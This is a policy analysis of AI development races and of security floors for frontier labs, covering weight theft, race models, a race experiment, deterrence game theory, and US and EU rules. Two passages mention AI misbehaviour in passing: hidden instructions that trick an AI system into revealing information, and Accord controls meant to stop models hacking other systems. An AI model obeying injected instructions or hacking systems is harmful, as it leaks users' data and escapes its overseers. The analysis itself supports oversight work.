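All these models make assumptions about how competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with people recruited online. It analysed 338 of the 471 recruits, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

Each participant played a company racing one competitor. A SAFE choice moved the company one step forward and an UNSAFE choice one and a half. UNSAFE also earned more in every round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of UNSAFE choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

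In a nine-round race, two players who always chose SAFE would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose UNSAFE could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Participants still chose UNSAFE 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, and the results supported none of them. They expected participants to choose UNSAFE less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The group with a maximum risk of 10% did choose UNSAFE somewhat more often than the others, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

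The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen SAFE in the previous round, each additional step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing UNSAFE by about 26%. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) when the researchers left out each participant's first choice. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE.

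The response to the competitor looks stronger. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the odds of a player choosing UNSAFE were about 80% higher after the competitor had chosen it. But the increase was only about 33%, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs choosing UNSAFE more often throughout. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from differences between pairs.

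The experiment is reasonable evidence that people take large risks to win a race, even when mutual caution would pay them far more, but weak evidence that falling behind causes them to do so. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, the stakes were a few pounds, and no participant had to answer to investors or a safety team.

### More rivals

In models that vary the number of developers, adding developers usually increases the danger, but an added developer represents something different in each model. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each added team is another random draw of capability, which tends to narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. Adding a team occasionally reduces the risk, however. If teams know only their own capability and enmity is below about one seventh, a third team makes the race safer, because the best of three teams is likely to be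 more capable than the best of two and can give up more speed for safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power and finds a 53% chance of catastrophe with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. That calculation assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given speed. If each lab instead adds its own danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

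The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent across the models, although they all assume that being first brings a large reward. The size of the effect is much less certain. Most of the increase Gan finds comes when a third lab is added, and it depends on the same fitted contest sensitivity as the other figures. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it can't settle the question.

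### Knowing how far rivals have got

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race that happens once and finds that information about rivals makes it more dangerous, because a team that learns how far behind it is can only respond by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the race lasts longer, so information also lets a firm see that its rival has broken an understanding, and the threat of a response can keep both firms at a safe pace.

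The older result also supports secrecy less than it first appears to. The safest teams in that model don't know even their own capability, a condition no frontier lab could imitate. If labs already know their own capability, also learning their rivals' can lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. In the table above, sharing that knowledge makes no difference at an enmity of 1 and lowers the risk from 56% to 42% at an enmity of 0.5. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, sharing raises the risk at an enmity of 0.5 from 19% to 23%.

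Jensen and colleagues report that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that publicly revealing capabilities generally reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. This fits the other models, since information is most harmful when a lagging developer can use it to win by taking risks with safety.

Frontier labs compete over many generations of AI models and can change speed, so the model of a longer race describes them better. But labs use new AI models internally for months before release, and Fudenberg and Koh show that such delays can make pacing impossible when the risk is barely high enough to support it.

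Gan considers a stronger form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace set by the common rule. If labs publish late or hold some findings back, some of the competition returns. Foreign rivals can also read whatever the labs publish.

### Leaders and followers

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, weaker teams choose less safety than stronger ones when each team knows only its own capability. The most capable team still wins, so the weaker teams' risk-taking does harm indirectly, by forcing the leader to be less safe.

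In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower also races at full speed while the leader waits. This is harmless in their model because the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a follower that is catching up doesn't add to it. The leader becomes dangerous when safety has fallen so far behind that the leader no longer benefits from waiting.

Jensen and colleagues show that the risk depends on whose mistakes can cause a disaster. If any developer can cause one, a weaker developer that cuts corners on safety is a danger even if it never wins. When safety is relatively easy, a moderate subsidy to the stronger developer can increase this danger, because the weaker one falls further behind and skimps on safety. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, a larger gap can reduce the danger, because the stronger developer faces less pressure to compete.

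A leader may also be able to persuade a follower to leave the race by sharing some of its technology. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Stafford and Trager, who found that a leader with a comfortable advantage gains from this trade. The trade fails when the two are nearly level, which is roughly the position of the leading American labs.

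## What changes when the cost is security against theft

In the race models, a disaster is an accident that careful development makes less likely. Theft is deliberate, so a thief can respond to a stronger defence by spending more, looking for another way in or giving up. The faults left in a lab's code don't adapt in this way when the lab tests it more thoroughly.

In most of the models, an accident destroys the prize for every developer. After a theft, the prize still exists, but the winner has to share it with the thief.

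Slowing down to avoid accidents only reduces a lab's lead. Strict security also reduces the lead, through the security tax, but it stops a follower from closing the gap by stealing.

### A race with theft added

Suppose that winning the race is worth *V* to a lab if its model stays secret and *kV* if someone steals it, where *k* is below 1. If the chance of theft is *t*, the winner can expect

(1 − *t*)*V* + *tkV* = *V*(1 − *t*(1 − *k*)).

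Cutting *t* by one percentage point gives the winner another 1% of (1 − *k*)*V*. This is the return on security, and it also raises the prize for coming first, so the lab gains more from every improvement in its chance of winning.

Suppose *V* is 100, *k* is 0.4, and strict security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. Two equal labs compete, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their total spending on speed. In such a contest, each lab spends a quarter of the prize.

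| | 50% chance of theft | 10% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize for the winner | 70 | 94 |
| Expected prize for each lab before the race | 35 | 47 |
| Value of one more percentage point of winning | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Each lab's spending on speed | 17.5 | 23.5 |

If both labs harden their security, each gains 12 points of expected prize and uses 6 of them to go faster. A lab that hardens alone breaks even if the security tax reduces its chance of winning from 50% to about 37%, and is worse off if the tax is larger.

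Economists who study innovation make a similar assumption. In the model of *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), a firm that fails to innovate gets access to its rival's innovation with a fixed probability. If that probability is high enough relative to the strength of competition, firms that pool their research can innovate more than firms that compete. This fits the idea that a firm invests less when a rival is likely to get the result.

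### How better security can intensify a race

*Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security against theft makes racing more attractive. Jordan infers this from two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would have a commercial or military reason to pay for training one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so each would have a huge incentive to race.

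The effect is larger when the loser is also the thief, because security then lowers the loser's expected payoff as well as raising the winner's. Suppose a theft would give the losing lab 30 points. With a 50% chance of theft, the winner expects 70 points and the loser 15, a difference of 55. With a 10% chance, they expect 94 and 3, a difference of 91. That difference is 65% larger, and in the same kind of contest the labs' spending on speed rises by the same percentage.

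Gan's model of three racing labs does not include theft, but it shows how a larger prize affects caution. If theft reduces only the commercial prize, and in the proportions in the table, better security makes the prize larger. A lab would then accept another month of delay only if it cut cumulative hazard by at least 8.0 percentage points, up from 6.9. Labs would therefore turn down some delays they would have accepted when theft was more likely.

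Security also hides a lab's progress from its rivals. A rival that can't tell how far ahead the lab is may speed up as a precaution. When the danger is high relative to profits, the firms modeled in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

However, making rivals more visible can backfire. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes a race model in which faster detection means firms lose less by waiting for proof that a rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, a little more transparency can therefore lead firms to wait when they would otherwise have stopped at once. Much faster detection makes early stopping possible again. So the secrecy that comes with security is most harmful when rivals could otherwise have checked on each other quickly and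 reliably.

Jordan thinks states could almost certainly steal models from the leading labs. He acknowledges that, by his own argument, this should deter investors, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round. One explanation is that theft has not been common enough to worry investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but undetected thefts would not be included.

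Another explanation is that the winner keeps most of the value after a theft. Even a thief who can run the model cheaply still has to win customers, and the lab may replace the model within months. If *k* is 0.8 and the chance of theft is 10%, the expected prize is already 98, and perfect security would add only 2 points. That would do little to intensify the race, but the lab would also have little reason to pay for the security. Both the effect on the race and the reason to pay grow if a stolen model can automate research or provide a military advantage, because *k* is then lower.

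### How better security can make room for caution

The opposite argument is that a leader has time to be careful if its rivals can't steal its work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less as the follower catches up.

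If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer than six months to reach it. With research at a constant speed, the time needed is

ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies about four times as much progress as the follower's own research, catching up takes about twice the original lead. In Gan's fuller model, in which research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and catching up takes 12 months.

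Gan then halves the rate of diffusion to represent better protection of algorithmic secrets. Catching up now takes 14.9 months instead of 12, and the leader can pause for up to 15.2 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. The leader continues safety research during the pause.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause, normal diffusion | 80% |
| 12-month pause, normal diffusion | 29% |
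| 12-month pause, diffusion halved | 25% |
| 15.2-month pause, diffusion halved | 18% |

About 60% of the reduction from 29% to 18% comes from the longer pause, so most of the benefit depends on the leader using the extra time for caution. Slower diffusion also gives the leader longer to respond if the follower secretly breaks a mutual agreement to pause.

These figures describe an invented scenario. Diffusion includes published research and the methods people take with them when they change jobs, so a lab would have to do much more than stop hackers to halve it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when either side completes its programme. If both programmes continue to the end, the leader's longest pause at normal diffusion reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

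### What decides between the two effects

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman offers a way to compare theft's effects on the prize and on the lead. When developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (how much worse it is to lose than to win). Theft can reduce the lead, and it reduces enmity because the loser can still get part of the prize.

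In the example where the loser is also the thief, the loser gets 15 points to the winner's 70 when theft is likely, so enmity is 0.79. When theft is unlikely, the loser gets 3 points to the winner's 94, and enmity is 0.97. The table applies these figures to a leader that starts 0.2 ahead.

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | 0.20 | 0.79 | 75% |
| Strict security, lead unchanged | 0.20 | 0.97 | 79% |
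| Strict security, longer lead | 0.30 | 0.97 | 69% |

Enmity rises by 23%, so strict security makes the race safer only if it lengthens the lead by more than 23%. The net change in the lead is the progress that rivals no longer steal minus the progress the lab loses to security measures. Even burdensome rules could make the race safer if the lab's secrets had been leaking quickly. If the lab was already hard to steal from, strict security would mostly slow it down and raise the stakes of winning.

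The effect of security also depends on when the theft would occur. During a race, protecting algorithmic secrets mainly preserves the lab's lead. The same is true of protecting the weights of its best model so far, if a rival could use that model to speed up its own research. Once the final model is finished, protecting its weights mainly preserves the prize.

A lab that tightens security only after a major theft gets the worst of both effects. The thief has already closed much of the gap, and whoever wins can now expect to keep the prize, so two nearly level competitors are racing for a more valuable prize than before. A lab that tightens security before its models can greatly speed up research is more likely to still have a lead to protect.

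The model also assumes that the leader wants to be safe and that only competition from the follower holds it back. A leader that cares mostly about the prize may use a protected lead to extend its advantage, and a commercial lab's investors may prefer this. Security is therefore more likely to reduce danger if the lab has already committed to specific safety work or a government requires it. Without either, the case that security intensifies racing is stronger.

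A follower that can no longer steal might also take more risks to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this tendency in their experiment, but their evidence is weak. A leader could reduce rivals' fear of a hidden breakthrough by letting independent inspectors confirm what its models can do. It could also give rivals limited access to its models through an interface, but they couldn't be sure the leader was offering its best one.

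### Who the thief is

How much a lab loses depends on who steals from it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, and separates harm to the developer's business from harm to society. A foreign state may use stolen weights for military work or its own research without selling anything in the lab's markets. Such a theft may leave the lab's position against its domestic rivals unchanged.

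Suppose that the winner keeps 95% of the prize after theft by a foreign state, but only 40% after theft by a competitor. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 10% raises the winner's expected share of the prize by 2 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second. A lab with a 50% chance of winning would therefore let that chance fall to about 49% to get this protection against the state, and to about 37% to get it against the competitor.

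If the public would also lose 200 points from theft by the foreign state, the same security would save the public 80 points and the winning lab only 2. This is an extreme case of the externality, and it means a lab may have little commercial reason to stop the threat that most concerns a government.

The difference is smaller if the state passes the weights to the lab's competitors, because the lab then loses customers abroad and perhaps at home. It is also smaller if someone publishes the weights, because domestic rivals can then study and run the model too, which shrinks the lab's lead over them. A lab with contracts from its own government could also lose them after a foreign theft.

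A competitor that takes algorithmic secrets does more direct damage, because it can use them in every later model. *Increased Compute Efficiency* finds that methods for using computing power efficiently now spread mainly through employees who switch companies. To prevent this, a lab would want to limit which staff know each secret and place restrictions on those who leave. Isolated networks and shielded buildings help less, because departing researchers remember the main ideas. A lab following its commercial interest might therefore spend heavily on internal secrecy and less on protecting its weights from theft by states.

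Anthropic's earlier safety policy, which it has since rewritten, is consistent with this. AI Lab Watch notes that the policy left protection against theft of weights by states to a later standard that Anthropic had not yet specified. This doesn't prove the point, because states are also the hardest attackers to stop, and a lab that cared equally about every thief might still have dealt with them last.

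### When defence deters an attack

The calculations so far assume that a lab's choice of security fixes the chance of theft, but that chance also depends on how much effort the thief makes. In the role-playing exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in every game. The players' choices suggest that people see theft as an obvious response to falling behind, though they are not evidence of how often real states steal.

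*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses the thief's decision. In this Stackelberg game, the defender first commits to how fast it finds its own weaknesses, *m*, and how fast it repairs a successful attack, *μ*. The attacker observes both rates and then chooses how hard to search for a weakness.

The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time that an attack works. Each unit of effort costs *c* and finds weaknesses at rate *r*. The first small amount of effort earns *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit, and later effort earns less. The attacker therefore gives up when

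*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Below that threshold, better defence reduces losses but does not stop the attacker from trying. With *v* = 4 and *r* = *c* = 1, the threshold is 4.

| Finding weaknesses (*m*) | Repair (*μ*) | Chance of a successful attack | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

A stronger defence can even lead the attacker to make more effort. If *μ* is 1 and the defender raises *m* from 0.25 to 1, the attacker increases its effort from 0.75 to 1 in response, but its chance of success still falls from 75% to 50%. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models investment in AI for cyberattack and defence, describes a related effect in which each addition to the defence increases the attacker's gain from investing in ways to weaken it.

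Full deterrence can be possible but cost the defender more than it is worth. Suppose a successful attack costs the defender 8 per unit of time. The defender starts with *m* and *μ* at 1, and raising them costs 1.5 and 2 per unit. Full deterrence would then cost about 3.4. The defender does better by spending 1.4 and accepting a one-in-three chance of a successful attack, with an expected loss of 1.6, for a total of 3.0.

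If the public also lost 4 per unit of time, and the defender counted this, the defender's loss would be 12 and full deterrence would be worthwhile. A lab that ignores the public's losses may therefore spend a reasonable amount on security, but still too little to make attackers give up.

Majumdar and Chavan designed the model for attacks on AI systems in use, such as hidden instructions that trick an AI system into revealing information. The model fits a long-running leak of algorithmic secrets fairly well, because a spy inside the lab's network keeps learning until someone cuts off their access. It fits the theft of weights less well, because once the thief has a complete copy, repairing the lab's systems doesn't undo the theft.

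For a one-off theft worth *G* to the thief, the condition for deterrence becomes *m* ≥ *Gr*/*c*, and repair no longer helps. If *G* is 4, with *r* and *c* still at 1, the lab must raise *m* to 4, whereas raising both *m* and *μ* to 2 was enough before. A fast response still matters while the thief is copying, because a frontier model's weights take time to transfer and a partial copy may be of little use. Limits on outbound data lengthen the transfer.

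Real thieves also know less about a lab's defences than thieves in the model do, and they can target a less secure lab instead of giving up.

In both versions, the defence needed for deterrence grows in proportion to what the thief stands to gain. If an AI model becomes twice as valuable to steal and attacks get no more expensive, the lab needs twice as much defence, as the theoretical model measures it. A state that fears losing a race may value a frontier model so highly that no lab could afford to deter it. Security can still slow the theft and make it less likely to succeed, which preserves some of the lab's lead.

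## Industry-wide security floors

When a lab hardens alone, a thief who would take any frontier model can turn to a less secure rival, and the lab may fall behind that rival as well. A security floor addresses both problems. It is a minimum standard of security that every covered lab must meet, and it has four elements:

- **Coverage:** which labs have to comply. A floor can select them by revenue, research spending or the computing power behind their models.
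- **Requirement:** what they have to do. A floor can name controls, such as approval by several people before anyone copies the weights, or an outcome, such as stopping ten professional hackers with $1 million.
- **Checking:** who finds out whether they comply. This could be the lab's own staff, an auditor or a government agency.
- **Consequence:** what happens to a lab that falls short, from bad publicity to a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop training.

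A lab faces no consequence for missing a target. Google's recommendation of SL4 for a model that could automate its AI research is a target, because Google allows itself to accept less. Information sharing doesn't require labs to act. They warn each other about attacks, and each decides how to respond. A pacing agreement limits how fast labs develop or release models. A lab could keep to one while leaving its weights poorly protected, and a lab at SL5 could still race as fast as its security allowed.

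### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on safety and security. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House committee that all six had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, and that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

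The Frontier Model Forum advises its members but doesn't bind them. Its *Publications* include a 2024 brief on basic security practices and a 2026 brief on securing AI agents, but no standard that members must meet. Meserole argues that new AI capabilities don't require new security practices, and that much of security depends on familiar ones such as access controls, continuous monitoring and penetration testing (having experts try to break in). This is true of RAND's lower security levels, but SL4 and SL5 rely on special hardware and isolated networks that few companies have. A floor built from familiar practices would therefore probably stay close to what members already do.

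The Forum doesn't include xAI, and its policy against lobbying keeps it from campaigning for a law that would cover xAI. Meserole did ask for clear guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to tell each other. Antitrust law also affects whether rivals may agree on a security floor.

AI companies' earlier promises to the US government are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* recorded pledges on safety, security and trust. Apple joined the 15 signatories in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The Trump administration has since made its own arrangements with the labs.

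### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers them a way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool and a minimum standard of practice.

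A company that signs must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for its models and their physical infrastructure, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. It must protect against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout a model's life, including threats from insiders.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), whether a company's security measures are adequate depends on its "Security Goal". Two signatories can therefore prepare for different attackers. The Code limits this freedom by adding that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If one lab shows that a stricter control works, its rivals may find it harder to defend a weaker one. The floor could therefore rise without a change to the Code's text, but how far it rises will depend on how firmly the EU's AI Office applies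 the state-of-the-art principle.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The website GPAI Safeguards reports that Meta refused to sign and that xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers theft. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show this another way.

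### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) relies on disclosure. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) defines as developers of frontier models who, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, and they must update it at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must also describe how the developer uses national and international standards.

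California's SB 53 doesn't require any particular level of protection, so a lab can comply by accurately describing weak security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a lab can also redact details to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. The redactions are reasonable, since a full description would help attackers, but they leave outsiders with little information for judging a lab's security.

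The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the threshold, and far less for the leading labs. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The amendments also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Because a thief can use stolen weights in secret, a lab might discover a theft long before anyone could identify any harm from it.

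SB 53 holds developers to the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise little in those frameworks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that labs will write one document for the law and another for themselves.

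### Security rules for Pentagon contractors

The most demanding provision is in the annual US defence law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) instructs the Pentagon to write security rules for companies that develop, store or host AI systems for it. The rules must cover model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build a system, so they protect algorithmic secrets as well. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the computer systems the government uses for intelligence and military work. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against any slowdown it would cause in AI development.

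Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the rules will reach contractors through procurement regulations and an existing certification programme. Contractors have nothing new to comply with until the Pentagon writes the rules. Congress asked for a progress report within 180 days, which ended in mid-June 2026.

Section 1513 covers only systems that the Pentagon acquires. It does not cover a model that a lab is still training or uses only for its own research, though a foreign state may want that model most. Some protection could still carry over, because a lab would have to guard the methods behind a system it has sold, and it may use the same methods in its next system.

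### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns government access to models before their release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners.

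The order sets conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk that protect a model while officials have access to it. It doesn't require labs to protect weights on their own systems, and it rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

Officials had shared a draft of the standards with the labs by late July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework by early August but had not published it by September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose who took part. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, adds that models under review are kept in secure environments and that open models are exempt.

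De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the lack of published criteria and deadlines. She points out that US export controls have long used public thresholds while keeping the government's methods of assessment secret. The same division would suit a security floor, because labs need to know that their rivals face the same requirement, and a secret framework can't assure them of that.

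### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. The Accord therefore lacks two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, but includes xAI, which is not in the Forum.

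The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee to oversee the other three.

The controls in the White House's AI Accord are meant to detect dangerous capabilities and to stop models from hacking other systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's four layers, and none of them mentions the theft of model weights. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

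The Accord could still provide a way to check that labs meet a security floor. If the signatories added protection of weights to the auditors' duties, the auditors could report on it to the same board committees. The signatories have also agreed to meet to establish standards, and legislation may follow, according to the text. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new government task force, announced on 4 October, has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

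### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essays

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes a binding law that includes security requirements. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. These companies would have to secure their whole development environment against both outsiders and insiders, and test their defences regularly. They would describe their security in general terms to the public and give details to a government agency on request.

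The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that companies would report serious security incidents within 15 days and the government would review the criteria for coverage at least annually. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also calls for labs to work with the government against "major threat actors".

The proposal is nearly a complete security floor, but it doesn't specify which attackers a lab must be able to stop, so labs at SL2 and SL4 could both claim to have a robust programme. Anthropic also wants fines linked to worldwide revenue, but it presents them as a way to deter dangerous deployments, not weak security.

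Amodei's November essay is mostly about pacing. Its five principles for legislation are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him calling for "strong security to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets", but he presents this as a companion to export controls on China. He also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, partly to allow time to improve security.

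The pacing principle comes closest to a security floor. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. If those safeguards included protection against theft, a lab with weak security would lose the right to train, a much heavier penalty than a $1 million fine. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own, which is much shorter than the period Amodei wants the law to require.

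| Measure | Labs covered | Requirement for protecting weights | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six members | Advice only | Nobody | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Adequate protection, judged against the company's Security Goal | EU AI Office | Report within five days; the AI Act applies |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published description of how they protect unreleased weights | California's Attorney General | Fine of up to $1 million |
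| Section 1513 | Pentagon AI contractors | Rules the Pentagon must write, up to the standard of national security systems | Pentagon certification | Probably loss of contracts |
| Order of June 2026 | Volunteers | None on the lab's own systems | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | None stated | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | No legal penalty |
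| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | Large developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | A programme covering the whole development environment | A government agency, on request | Report within 15 days; fines aimed at dangerous deployment |

Only the EU Code and Section 1513 constrain how well a lab protects its weights. The Code lets companies choose the attacker they prepare for, and Section 1513 covers only part of a lab's work. Neither commits all the leading labs to a specific security level, such as SL3 or SL4.

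### Pledges that bind once enough rivals join

Labs could create a security floor themselves, but a voluntary floor can fail if an important lab stays out, if a member cheats, or if the members set it at what they already do. A conditional pledge is meant for labs that would tighten security if their rivals did. Each lab promises to meet a standard, and the promise takes effect only when a set number of rivals have made it too. Google's and OpenAI's policies do almost the opposite, letting each company accept weaker protection when others are less careful.

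In the two-lab game, suppose that each lab loses 60 points if a theft occurs and the pledge takes effect only when both sign. A lab that signs gets 44 points if its rival also signs and stays at 14 if the rival doesn't, so signing carries no risk. The pledge removes the fear of being the only lab to tighten security, but a lab can still gain by cheating when losses from theft are small, so the pledge still needs inspections.

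With more labs, a pledge's chance of taking effect depends on how many signatures it requires. If a lab has four rivals that are each 80% likely to sign, a pledge that needs all five labs has only a 41% chance of taking effect. If four are enough, the chance rises to 82%, but half of that comes from cases in which one lab stays out, and a thief who would accept any frontier model would then rob that lab. A two-stage pledge might help. The labs could start the inexpensive measures and begin preparing secure buildings once four had signed, and adopt the rules that slow research once the fifth had signed.

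Labs making a conditional pledge can still choose an easy standard. If all of them already meet it, the pledge takes effect at once and changes nothing. Before the pledge takes effect, an outside auditor could publish how many controls each signatory would have to add. If none had to add any, the public would know that the labs had promised only what they were already doing.

### Levels that rise on set dates

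A floor that starts at current practice can still be useful if it rises on a schedule. For instance, labs might agree to reach SL3 in 2027 and SL4 in 2029. Fixed dates give builders and chipmakers a reason to start their slowest work now. Labs can also spread one-time projects over several years, and rebuild their research tools between training runs instead of delaying a run.

Labs may try to postpone a scheduled increase in the security floor as the date approaches. Making the increase automatic unless an outside body agrees to a delay can make this harder. Each increase gives a lab that stays out a larger advantage, because the gap between its security tax and everyone else's grows. Each new level also creates another chance to cheat, particularly on recurring rules such as two-person approval, which staff can quietly stop following.

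A date chosen in advance may also be wrong. If AI automates research sooner than labs expect, the most valuable models will arrive before SL4 does. A lab could instead tie each security level to what its models can do, as labs already do in "if-then commitments", which promise certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, describes these commitments as often vague and exploratory. He defends them because companies can adopt an imperfect rule early and improve it, whereas rigorous methods could take decades. But if a lab can easily change its rule, it can also weaken it. A floor could combine both approaches by setting a deadline for each level and requiring that level earlier if a model reaches a certain capability.

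### Outside tests that reveal no secrets

Tests mainly address the problem of labs cheating on a security floor. A lab could place dummy files on the same systems as its weights and hire outsiders to steal them. The testers would give the full report to the lab and publish only whether the lab had passed and which class of attacker they had imitated. Rivals would learn whether the lab met the floor but nothing about its models or network layout.

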